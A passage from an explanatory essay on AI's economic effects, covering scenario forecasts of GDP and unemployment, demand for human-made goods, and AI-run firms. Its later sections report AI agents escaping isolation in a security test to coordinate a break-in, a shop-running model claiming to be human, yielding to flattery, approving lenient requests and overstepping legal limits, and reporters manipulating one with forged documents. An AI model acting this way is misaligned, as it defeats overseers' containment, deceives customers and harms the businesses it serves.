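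AI can help a worker do a task faster, or it can automate the task, which moves the pay for it from labour to capital. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs then look for work, mostly in non-cognitive occupations. The search takes time because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. In some scenarios AI also creates new tasks for people.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
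| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
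| Labour's share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment of cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The top six rows are assumptions or follow directly from them, and the bottom five are results. Even in the extreme scenario, 70% of the economy's work is still done without AI. Growth of 15.4% would still be far above anything in recent American history. The fastest year of the dot-com boom, 1999, reached 4.7%.

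This model has weak links too, and they benefit the people who work in them. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, but pay in other occupations is 33.6% higher. When AI makes building plans cheap, for example, more projects need electricians. This result depends on the assumption that robots don't improve quickly, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If robots could do electrical work, electricians could lose their gains.

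The extreme scenario also needs a very large amount of new capital. Without AI, the model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP. In the extreme scenario, it is 56% larger than that by 2030, so the economy would have to build extra data centres and other capital worth nearly two years of GDP in the three and a half years after mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more investment than past saving would support, but argue that investors worldwide can fund data centres, which take only a year or two to build. Even so, the investment needed makes 15% growth by 2030 look very hard to reach, however capable AI becomes.

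A shortage of capital wouldn't necessarily help workers. When Korinek and colleagues assume that investment responds only a third as strongly, extreme change raises GDP by 21% instead of 32%. But average pay is then 9.2% lower than without AI, because scarce capital earns a higher return and more of the gain goes to its owners.

The unemployment figures depend on how fast pay adjusts. If cognitive workers' pay fell immediately to whatever level would keep them employed, it would be 42% lower in the extreme scenario, and only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, 24% would be unemployed. The model also leaves out the lost spending that drives the AI layoff trap, so it can't show layoffs in one industry causing more in another.

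Other omissions could make the model understate AI's effects. In the model, AI speeds up research only slightly, partly because research still needs physical work, another weak link. The stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario than without AI. According to Anthropic, more than one economist who read a draft thought this underestimated AI's effect on technological progress. Some readers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

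The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the small effects visible in 2026 are compatible with all of them. A year or two of small effects wouldn't rule out the extreme scenario.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by a quarter, but workers as a whole earn about as much as they would have without AI. If the economy would have produced $100 in 2030 without AI, workers would have received 60% of it, or $60. In the extreme scenario it produces $132 and workers receive 45%, which is still about $60. The extra $32 goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%. Average pay for people in work is 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI, but about 8% fewer people have jobs, which nearly cancels out the gain.

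In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) takes this as support for his view that labour income needn't fall even if labour's share falls a lot. He reran the model over ten years and found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario.

His general point is correct, but the balance in this case depends partly on the assumptions chosen. If capital responds only a third as strongly, labour income in the extreme scenario falls by about a sixth. If investors supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return, it rises by about a sixth. In another case from Korinek and colleagues, with smaller productivity gains, little new capital and heavy automation, GDP rises by 7.2% but labour income falls, and fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain. Another problem with Tabarrok's ten-year version is that it assumes slow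 progress in robots well past the date at which Korinek and colleagues stop.

Some workers can lose heavily even if total labour income stays the same. In the extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, while other workers' total pay rises by about the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the cognitive workers' income would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly what America spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. They say no one has ever been compensated for technological change on this scale.

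Tabarrok thinks they are too pessimistic about this. Over ten years, much of the adjustment could happen without layoffs, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. Governments could also tax consumption instead of wages. If they shifted taxes worth 5% of GDP in this way, and workers did 45% of the economy's spending, workers would save 5% of GDP in wage taxes and pay 2.25% of GDP in new consumption taxes, leaving them ahead by 2.75% of GDP. He adds that governments have found large sums quickly before, as when the US paid unemployment benefits worth about 2.5% of GDP in 2020.

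Retirement and new entrants would probably make a real difference over a decade, though he admits they would do little by 2030. The tax shift helps less if workers spend more of their income than owners do, since workers then account for more than 45% of spending. It also does little for someone with no wages to tax. Unemployment benefits in 2020 were temporary and less than a third the size of the transfer Korinek and colleagues describe.

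### What do the public and the experts expect?

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, and how much of the work within its abilities people would actually use it for in 2030. They also asked how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone or with a person, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They didn't ask for GDP forecasts.

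Of the respondents, 58% expected AI to be able to build a working software product by 2030, and 52% expected it to run a small online business with no employees by then. They were more divided on a Nobel-level scientific discovery, which 39% expected AI to make by 2030 and 40% said it would never make.

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through their model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ranged from a GDP gain of 3% to one of 19%. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. Most of those surveyed did not, and they may have been less sure what to expect.

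*Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) summarises a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters, who expected significant advances in AI by 2030. In the fastest scenarios they considered, economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, and a smaller share of people would be in the labour force. These forecasts are conditional on very rapid progress, so they don't show that the experts consider such growth likely.

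A fall in the labour force is also different from a rise in unemployment, because people who lose their jobs count as unemployed only while they look for another. Those who give up looking have left the labour force. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the labour force grows at the same rate with or without AI, so people who lose their jobs always keep looking. If many gave up instead, official unemployment could stay well below 12% even if just as many people had lost their jobs.

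Economists who expect AI to have small effects can still think it worth preparing for larger ones. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Yet in July 2026 he was among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter about AI's economic effects. They urged policymakers to prioritise research and put guardrails in place before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune.

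## Would demand for human-made goods keep people at the centre?

Customers value some goods and services because a person provides them. Economists call these *human-intrinsic goods*. Better machines could eventually do every task that now holds up production, but they couldn't supply these goods. Even a robot that played the piano as well as any human couldn't give a human recital. The models in which labour's share of income falls to zero leave these goods out. If people came to spend most of their money on them, labour's share could stay high even under full automation.

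### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas defines the *relational sector* as the part of the economy where the human is part of what the customer buys. It extends well beyond art to work such as teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. Only the notes need a person, which weakens the example. In Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek uses a wider set of examples of jobs that machines could in theory have taken over long ago.

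Imas bases his forecast on what happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on manufactured goods and later on services. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. If AI makes most goods cheap, people will again have money left over, and Imas expects much of it to go to the relational sector.

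Rich households already spend this way. The top fifth of American households spends about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas thinks labour's share of income may well fall, but that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy. He points out that relational services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

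That figure counts jobs, so we can't tell from it whether customers prefer a human. Parents pay a nursery because somebody has to look after their child, and so far that has had to be a person. They might or might not still pay for a person if a robot were just as safe and kind. Some of these jobs may also depend more on the law than on customers' tastes. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) separates work that people value for a practitioner's presence, or for the story of how an object was made, from work that needs a licensed human to take responsibility. A therapist both offers presence and takes legal responsibility, so a change in the law could remove part of the demand for human therapists and leave the rest.

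### What do people pay for a human?

Imas argues that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them, a desire that more income doesn't satisfy. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024), Imas and Madarász found that people would pay more for a product when the experimenters barred others from getting it. According to Imas, willingness to pay roughly doubled when participants learned that a random group would miss out. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. But this is evidence that people will pay for exclusivity, which isn't limited to human-made goods. A private beach is exclusive too.

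In a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had supposedly contributed. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21%. Imas attributes the difference to buyers feeling that AI could always make another.

If a human-made print and an AI print were each worth $100 when many copies existed, the only copy of the human-made print would sell for $144 and the only copy of the AI print for $121, a premium of $23, or 19%. Such a premium could support many artists if it stayed at $23 or grew as AI prints got cheaper. If it stayed at 19% and the AI print fell to $1, the human-made one would sell for $1.19. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen.

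Other experiments have had mixed results. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half of them believed the author Jason Brown had written it, and the rest knew it was by AI. Those who knew rated it lower, especially for authenticity. But both groups were willing to give up about 18 cents of a 50-cent bonus, on average, to read the ending. The label made no significant difference even among the 36% who said they would pay more for human writing. The bonus was small, and the participants were already halfway through the story, so the label might matter more to someone choosing a book.

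*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports that listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human ones on average. When they learned that a song was by AI, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. The label had this effect mainly on pop listeners, and it had no such effect in an earlier experiment with electronic dance music.

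People sometimes prefer to deal with a machine. In experiments that Brown summarises for MIT's business school, most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI and would pay more for the human. But most preferred the AI when they would have to reveal something embarrassing.

A preference for human work also does little to help workers if buyers can't tell which goods were made by people. Friedrichsen and colleagues put streaming revenue from recorded music at $20.4 billion in 2024, of which 70%, or about $14.3 billion, went to artists and their labels in proportion to their streams. If unlabelled AI songs took a fifth of all streams and total revenue stayed the same, human artists and their labels would lose nearly $3 billion a year, even if every listener preferred human singers.

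### How a mild preference can have a large effect

Even a weak preference for human work could, in theory, give labour nearly all of people's spending. Trammell shows how in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), although he ends up arguing that it probably won't happen. He supposes that a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, *K*, and human-intrinsic goods, *L*:

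*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Nobody needs human-intrinsic goods to live well. Machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 points of satisfaction and human-intrinsic goods at most 1, however much of each the person has.

Market prices are proportional to the value of one more unit of each good, so we need these values to work out how people divide their spending. One more unit of machine-made goods adds satisfaction at a rate of 10e^(−*K*), and one more unit of human-intrinsic goods at a rate of e^(−*L*). Each person can do only so much work, so *L* stays fixed at 1, and the rate for human-intrinsic goods stays at about 0.37. Machines can multiply, so *K* grows.

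| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more unit | Machine-made goods that one human-intrinsic good can buy | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 810 | 99% |

In the middle row, people spend 5 × 0.067, or about 0.34, on machine-made goods and 0.37 on human-intrinsic goods, which make up 52% of the total. In the last row, machine-made goods still provide 94% of people's satisfaction but take only 1% of their spending. Similarly, water keeps us alive but is cheap, because one more glass is worth very little to someone with a working tap. Trammell thinks people with warehouses full of cars, clothes and food would likewise rather have a concert ticket than twice as much of everything else.

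Labour's share rises in this example because the value of machine-made goods eventually falls by more than half each time their quantity doubles. This happens under any formula that limits how much satisfaction machine-made goods can give.

Human work is also a luxury in this example. With the prices in the middle row and an average budget of $100,000 a year, someone with less than about $38,000 buys only machine-made goods. The average person spends about half of their budget on human-intrinsic goods, someone with $200,000 spends about two-thirds, and the share rises towards five-sixths for the very rich.

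Standard growth models miss this partly because they treat output as a single substance that people can consume or turn into machines. In such a model, labour keeps a high share only if making machines also requires people, which is implausible under full automation. In Trammell's model, robots build robots by themselves, but consumers still want some things from people. Suppose half of the robots build robots, each of these builds one every two years, and 5% of all robots wear out each year. The number of robots then grows by 20% a year. Machine-made goods per person would rise from 1 to 10 in under 13 years, and labour's share of consumer spending from 9% to 99%, without anyone working more.

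The models also usually assume that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. This makes it easier to add up everyone's consumption, but it means that nothing, including human work, can be a luxury that takes a larger share of spending as people get richer.

### Why labour's share could fall anyway

Trammell expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in labour's share but not to reverse it. One reason is that other things would also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, metals, historical artefacts and uncrowded roads, and these could take a growing share of spending too. *Economics in the Age of AI*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, adds land and energy to the list. Human performance doesn't start with a larger share of the economy than these. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less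 than 0.6%.

Contests can also stop machine-made goods from losing their value. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each use 100 hours of AI legal work. If both increase this to 200 hours, neither is more likely to win, and an extra hour changes the odds about half as much as before. The companies buy twice as many hours, but each is worth half as much to them, so legal work keeps its share of spending while chairs lose theirs. If the larger army almost always won, military spending could take an ever larger share, because each side would still want to outspend the other. Spending on lawsuits would shrink if the outcome came to depend only on the evidence once both sides were well prepared.

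People might also never get enough of some things machines provide, such as extra years of life or chances to help others. Even a weak desire of this kind would reverse the result. Suppose an extra unit of machine-made goods always has some use worth 0.01, a thousandth of what the first unit was worth. Labour's share of spending then peaks at about 80% and falls to 27% at 100 units of machine-made goods per person and 4% at 1,000.

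As the alternatives improve, people also give up more by spending time on human services. Trammell thinks that most people will eventually prefer driverless taxis, and that rich people who prefer them wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free. If machines could offer a far better evening than a play with human actors, a free theatre ticket might not tempt many people either. In his formula for this case, people stop using human services altogether once an hour with machines is worth more than an hour with a person. That prediction is too extreme, because people like variety and might still want an occasional evening at the theatre.

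But people's limited time would seriously constrain how much work the relational sector could provide. If everyone in a community worked 30 hours a week in one-to-one services, they would also have to spend an average of 30 hours a week receiving them. The limit isn't strict, because children and patients can receive many hours of care, and handmade goods take up little of the buyer's time.

Trammell's most important reason is that inventors keep finding new uses for capital. If Coke and 7Up were the only soft drinks, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit, 7Up would become almost worthless and most spending would go to Coke. In reality, Americans now drink far more soda per person than they did a century ago, but Coca-Cola Original's share of soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. The additional soda came in hundreds of new varieties, because companies had a reason to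 invent drinks that people might like as much as Coke and no reason to flood the market with a single one.

The table shows how much this matters in Trammell's example. In the last column, each time the quantity of machine-made goods grows tenfold, inventors find ten times as many things worth making, so an extra unit is always worth the same.

| Machine-made goods per person | Labour's share with no new uses | With one use that never loses its value | With new products that keep pace |
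|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 79% | 1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 27% | 0.1% |

The result therefore depends much more on what machines will be able to offer than on how strongly people prefer human work.

### The race between preferences and technology

The history of new products supports Trammell. Singers receive a tiny share of income today, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would spend nearly all of their income on singers once they had enough horses, cheese and yurts. People instead bought new products such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

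In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, a study of the United States, the economist Joachim Hubmer found that two forces have pushed up labour's share of income. Machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Labour's measured share fell anyway, because technology made capital more useful across the economy. Hubmer divided spending into a fixed set of 362 goods, but Trammell points out that each includes many varieties, and that new varieties have tended to use more capital than the ones they replaced.

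Imas reads the same study as evidence that demand for labour rises with income even when technology pushes it down. Both readings are fair, but neither shows what would happen under full automation. Hubmer measured how much labour goes into a product, not whether buyers care that a person made it. Rich households may buy more haircuts simply because robots can't cut hair yet. Much of the technology that lowered labour's share replaced work that customers had never cared about, so its effect is weak evidence about work they do care about.

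New products don't always favour capital either. In *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, Struck and Velic (2019) explain that labour has kept a large share of income through centuries of automation because demand has shifted towards more sophisticated goods. This makes sense if new goods need skilled people to make them at first, but they would no longer need that help once machines could make a new product from the day it was invented.

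Imas suggests looking at what billionaires buy today, such as handmade clothes, original art and food prepared by personal chefs. In a comment under the essay, Trammell replied that the rich have probably favoured human work since the Dark Ages, yet society has become hundreds of times richer since then without spending much on human performers. What the rich buy today may therefore be a poor guide to what a richer middle class would buy in future. Imas answered that performers are too narrow an example, and that today's rich, unlike medieval lords, can already choose cheap machine-made alternatives.

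Imas is right that performers are only a small part of what he means. If people insisted on human teachers, nurses and carers, labour could keep a substantial share for a long time. But today's billionaires can't choose a robot that teaches or nurses as well as the best human, so their spending doesn't show whether people would still choose humans if such robots existed. Imas also goes beyond his evidence when he says that the desire for exclusivity ensures a substantial share for labour, because the rich can satisfy that desire in other ways, such as by owning a sports team or a rocket company.

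### A high share for whom?

Labour could keep a substantial share of income while most workers earned very little. Suppose an economy has a million workers and a total income of $100 billion, 30% of which goes to labour. If the workers divide this equally, each earns $30,000. If 100 famous performers earn $250 million each, they take $25 billion, and everyone else earns about $5,000 on average. Labour's share is 30% in both cases. Trammell thinks that if only a few top entertainers kept labour's share up, this would raise most of the same concerns about inequality as a fall in the share to zero.

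The outcome would depend on which goods and services people wanted specifically from humans. Millions of people can listen to the same singer, but a carer can look after only a few people at a time, so spending on care would be divided among many more workers than spending on music.

Rising incomes have helped workers at both ends of the pay scale. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that as Americans get richer, they buy more of the things that rely heavily on high-skilled and low-skilled occupations. This effect explains 42% of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the rise in low-skilled workers'. The second figure is above 100% because other forces pushed low-skilled workers' relative wages down. The finding is encouraging for workers such as carers and waiters, but it comes from a period when machines couldn't do their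 jobs.

Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making standardised goods for richer ones, the kind of work AI would make cheap. A factory worker in Bangladesh can't easily move to a rich country and retrain for a job such as nursery teaching.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Economists don't have the data to settle this disagreement. Imas told Patel that there are no data on consumers' demand elasticities, which describe how much people's purchases change when prices or incomes change.

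The human share of spending on a service depends partly on how much more of the machine version people use when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price of AI therapy halves and spending on human therapists stays the same. The human share of therapy spending rises if people use less than twice as much AI therapy, because they then spend less on it in total, and falls if they use more than twice as much. Measuring this response would be most informative for services in which the machine is already as good as the person.

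Economists could also compare households with the same purchasing power in different years. If a household with $100,000 to spend in 2035 bought fewer human services than one with the equivalent amount in 2025, this would support Trammell's view that new products draw spending away from people, provided machines had not become better at those services. Imas compares rich and poor households in the same year, which can't show this effect because both have the same products to choose from.

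Either comparison would require knowing how much of the price of a service people pay for having a human provide it. Chan and Cutler (2026), in *AI as Doctors*, registered a survey that asks people to choose between AI and human doctors at a range of prices. The choices are hypothetical, which is a serious weakness because in Abel and Johnson's experiment, people who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so with their own money. In a better test, a clinic or school would offer human and AI versions of the same service at randomly varied prices for years, as the AI improved and its novelty wore off.

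## Could AI systems run whole companies?

An AI system could be good enough to replace a company's workers long before anyone had reason to trust it to run the company. A manager's decisions determine whether everyone else's work is useful, and management mistakes take longer to show. If a chair company wrongly decides to move into office furniture, for example, it can waste a thousand good drawings, and the owner may need years to discover the mistake. A bad drawing, by comparison, spoils one chair, and a client can reject it the same day.

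### Why firms exist, and what limits their size

The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why people work for companies when they could sell their services to one another job by job. He argued that buying on a market means finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing a contract, whereas a manager can just tell an employee what to do. But giving instructions gets harder as a firm grows, because managers lose track of what is going on. A firm therefore expands until organising one more activity in-house would cost as much as buying it from outside.

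AI could lower both the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of dealing with outside suppliers, so Coase's theory doesn't tell us whether firms would grow or shrink. Suppose a chair company keeps its own upholstery workshop because managing it costs $5 per chair, while dealing with an outside upholsterer would cost $8. If AI managers cut the first cost to $2 and AI purchasing agents cut the second to $1, the company would close the workshop and buy from outside. The internet had a similar effect, according to The Breakdown's *The Coasean Singularity is nigh*. Once websites and email made it cheaper to compare prices and negotiate, companies such as Apple, Dell and Nike came to coordinate suppliers around the world.

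### Copies of the chief executive

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects AI to lower the internal cost much more. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and so relies on filtered reports. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the company had chips for. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central copy would absorb what the others learned, so a customer's complaint to one copy could reach the copy designing the product without passing through five layers of management.

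Patel thinks such firms would also improve faster than human ones. A successful company today can't reproduce itself, because its habits and know-how are in its employees' heads. A company made of software could copy a team that worked well and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. It could also spend heavily on computing for its most important decisions. He suggests Google might find it worthwhile to spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, since one strategic insight could be worth billions.

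Patel doesn't conclude that one firm would take over the economy. A very large firm that plans everything internally can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses would still correct it. He also sees a new problem for shareholders, who would know no more than they do now while the AI managers knew everything. He gives only a 25% chance that such firms would work roughly this way.

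The weakest part of his argument is the claim that copies would have no conflicts of interest with the company. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a security test found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They coordinated on a large scale, but for a purpose that OpenAI hadn't given them. If a company's managers all had the same mistaken idea of their job, the company would be worse off than if they disagreed.

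### People in a company that works at machine speed

If AI managers worked as Patel imagines, people might find it hard to work alongside them. Patel raised this problem with Imas and Trammell. Part of the problem is that AI workers would have to wait for people to respond. Suppose a project needs 60 decisions, one after another, and AI workers need ten minutes of work before each. If a human manager takes 50 minutes to respond each time, the project takes 60 hours. With an AI manager that responds in a minute, it takes 11 hours.

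If each hour of delay costs the company $100, the human manager's involvement costs $4,900, or about $82 per decision. For most decisions, her involvement isn't worth that much. The company could involve her in only the six most important ones and finish in about 16 hours, which may well be the best arrangement while her judgement is better than the AI's. But she would then see only a tenth of the decisions and depend on AI summaries to understand even those. Most of the company would be running without her, even though nobody had decided to remove her.

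A person is also harder for an AI system to brief than another copy of the same model. The copy can receive the full record of the work so far, while a person needs an explanation and may miss whatever it leaves out. This would affect human employees at every level, since an AI team might finish a job in less time than it takes to explain part of it to someone.

### Competence and coordination

All of this assumes that AI systems work together well. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) treat that as an open question and argue that it matters more than how well one AI does alone. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. Their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), sets out the mathematics.

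Imas and colleagues distinguish *competence*, or skill at particular tasks, from *coordination*, the ability to work with others. In their example, a product needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. They call this gain from combining uneven people "mosaic intelligence". They also tested 100 people in six fields and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026).

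Output per member in a firm of *m* members is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

Here *L* is competence and *c* is the members' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the loss from having to coordinate everyone, which keeps growing with the firm as long as *c* is below 1. Output per member is therefore highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

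Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. At 0.9 the best size is about 17, at 0.99 it is 174, and at 0.999 it is 1,749. From 1 upwards there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member. Competence doesn't affect the best size. If every member became ten times as good at their tasks, the firm would produce ten times as much, but its best size would stay the same.

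The example also includes two coordinators, who score only 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. They would come last in any individual test. Yet adding one to a team of six raises its output from about 83 to 91, so in a market without AI they earn 2.41, nearly ten times the 0.25 they could get outside this work. Coders and writers earn 4.15. (The unit is the cost of running one copy of an AI.)

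Imas and colleagues then add AI at four levels of ability. Firms can sell in a large market, where buyers take any amount at the going price, or in a small one, where demand is soon met.

| | Best size of an AI-only firm | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| *Minimal AGI*: about as good as an average person at tasks and coordination | About 7 copies | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
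| *Supercompetent*: better than anyone at both tasks, no better at coordination | About 7 copies | Earn 0.39, in the small market | Earn 0.48, working with AI |
| *Supercooperative*: coordination above 1, tasks no better than the best person | No limit | All have work, in the small market | Some have no work |
| *Superintelligence*: better than anyone at everything, coordination above 1 | No limit | Have work, in the small market | Have no work |

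With supercompetent AI, human coordinators are worth more than human experts, because each coordinator makes a whole team of very able AI copies more productive. That advantage disappears with supercooperative AI, when a single giant firm serves the large market. Coders and writers still have work then because they are cheaper than AI copies, which is the comparative advantage Smith relies on. Imas and colleagues describe only the threshold of superintelligence, and leave open what would happen to these jobs if AI kept improving.

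### Why pay would move first

In the minimal AGI case, nobody loses a job and human teams still outperform AI teams, but coders' and writers' pay falls by 30%. Human experts earn a lot at first because there are only twelve of them and buyers want far more than they can make. AI copies are worse, but firms can run as many as they like. The copies meet the remaining demand and drive the price down to the cost of AI production, and human teams have to sell at that price too.

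Pay can fall for a long time before employment is affected, because workers who earn 4.15 and whose alternative is worth 0.25 will stay even if their pay halves. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the size of firms.

Although a coder's pay falls by 30%, the figures in the example imply that the product's price falls by about 31%, so her pay still buys as much of the product as before. She is worse off to the extent that she spends her pay on other things. The coordinators are worse off whatever they buy, because their pay falls by 46%, more than the price does.

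The prediction also depends on wages being free to fall. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of the AI layoff trap, wages are fixed, so firms cut jobs instead. In practice, wages are partly free to fall. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, but they can offer new staff less, and freelancers' rates can change with every contract. If Imas and colleagues are right, the effect should appear first in the freelance market.

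AI can displace workers gradually or all at once, depending on which of its abilities improves. Imas and colleagues test this after raising the pay people could get elsewhere to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. If AI gets better at tasks, with coordination fixed at 0.96, mixed firms gradually replace their human specialists. If AI's coordination improves instead, with task scores fixed at 4, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper than all-human firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once, with no earlier fall in employment figures to signal the loss.

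### How well do AI systems coordinate now?

Imas and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems coordinate badly. Teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks in one set of tests, because agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing work over or didn't check results properly. In another study, adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Adding agents also improves performance only about half as much as letting a single agent reason for longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, and says agents trained as a team easily end up working separately.

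These results make an AI company of Patel's kind look far off. They are weaker evidence about how quickly that could change, because developers have put much more effort into single agents than into teams. Copies of an AI system also don't have some of the problems that make human organisations hard to run, such as poor memory and competing career ambitions. Nobody has measured where AI stands on the model's coordination scale, and most benchmarks don't measure coordination.

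Even if AI passed the threshold, the giant firm might not appear. Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and say that regulation, rival AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts would probably prevent it. They also assume that the price of compute stays the same however much a firm rents. A firm trying to run billions of copies would push up the price of chips and electricity, which could stop its growth long before coordination problems did. The model also includes only costs inside the firm, but AI agents could make it cheaper to buy from other firms too, as the internet did.

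*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass difficult problems to more knowledgeable managers. In this model, AI takes over some people's jobs and also changes which workers work under which managers, so it can affect even people whose jobs it doesn't take over.

### Shops run by AI

The best-known attempt to let an AI run a real business is Anthropic's Project Vend, a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025, during the project's first phase. It chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers in the office chat, while staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work.

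Claude's shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers talked it into discounts, including 25% off for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a day or so, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

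For the second phase, which it reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) and gave the shop better software for tracking customers and stock. It also opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Much of the improvement seems to have come from a simple requirement that the AI look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, but it was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It came from the same family of models as the shopkeeper and had the same tendency to please people. This is small but direct evidence against the idea that copies supervise one another well.

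The AI managers also didn't know the limits of their authority. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. After some thefts, the shopkeeper offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found a similar machine in their newsroom even easier to manipulate in late 2025. They persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. They also used forged board documents to convince it that its AI chief executive no longer had authority.

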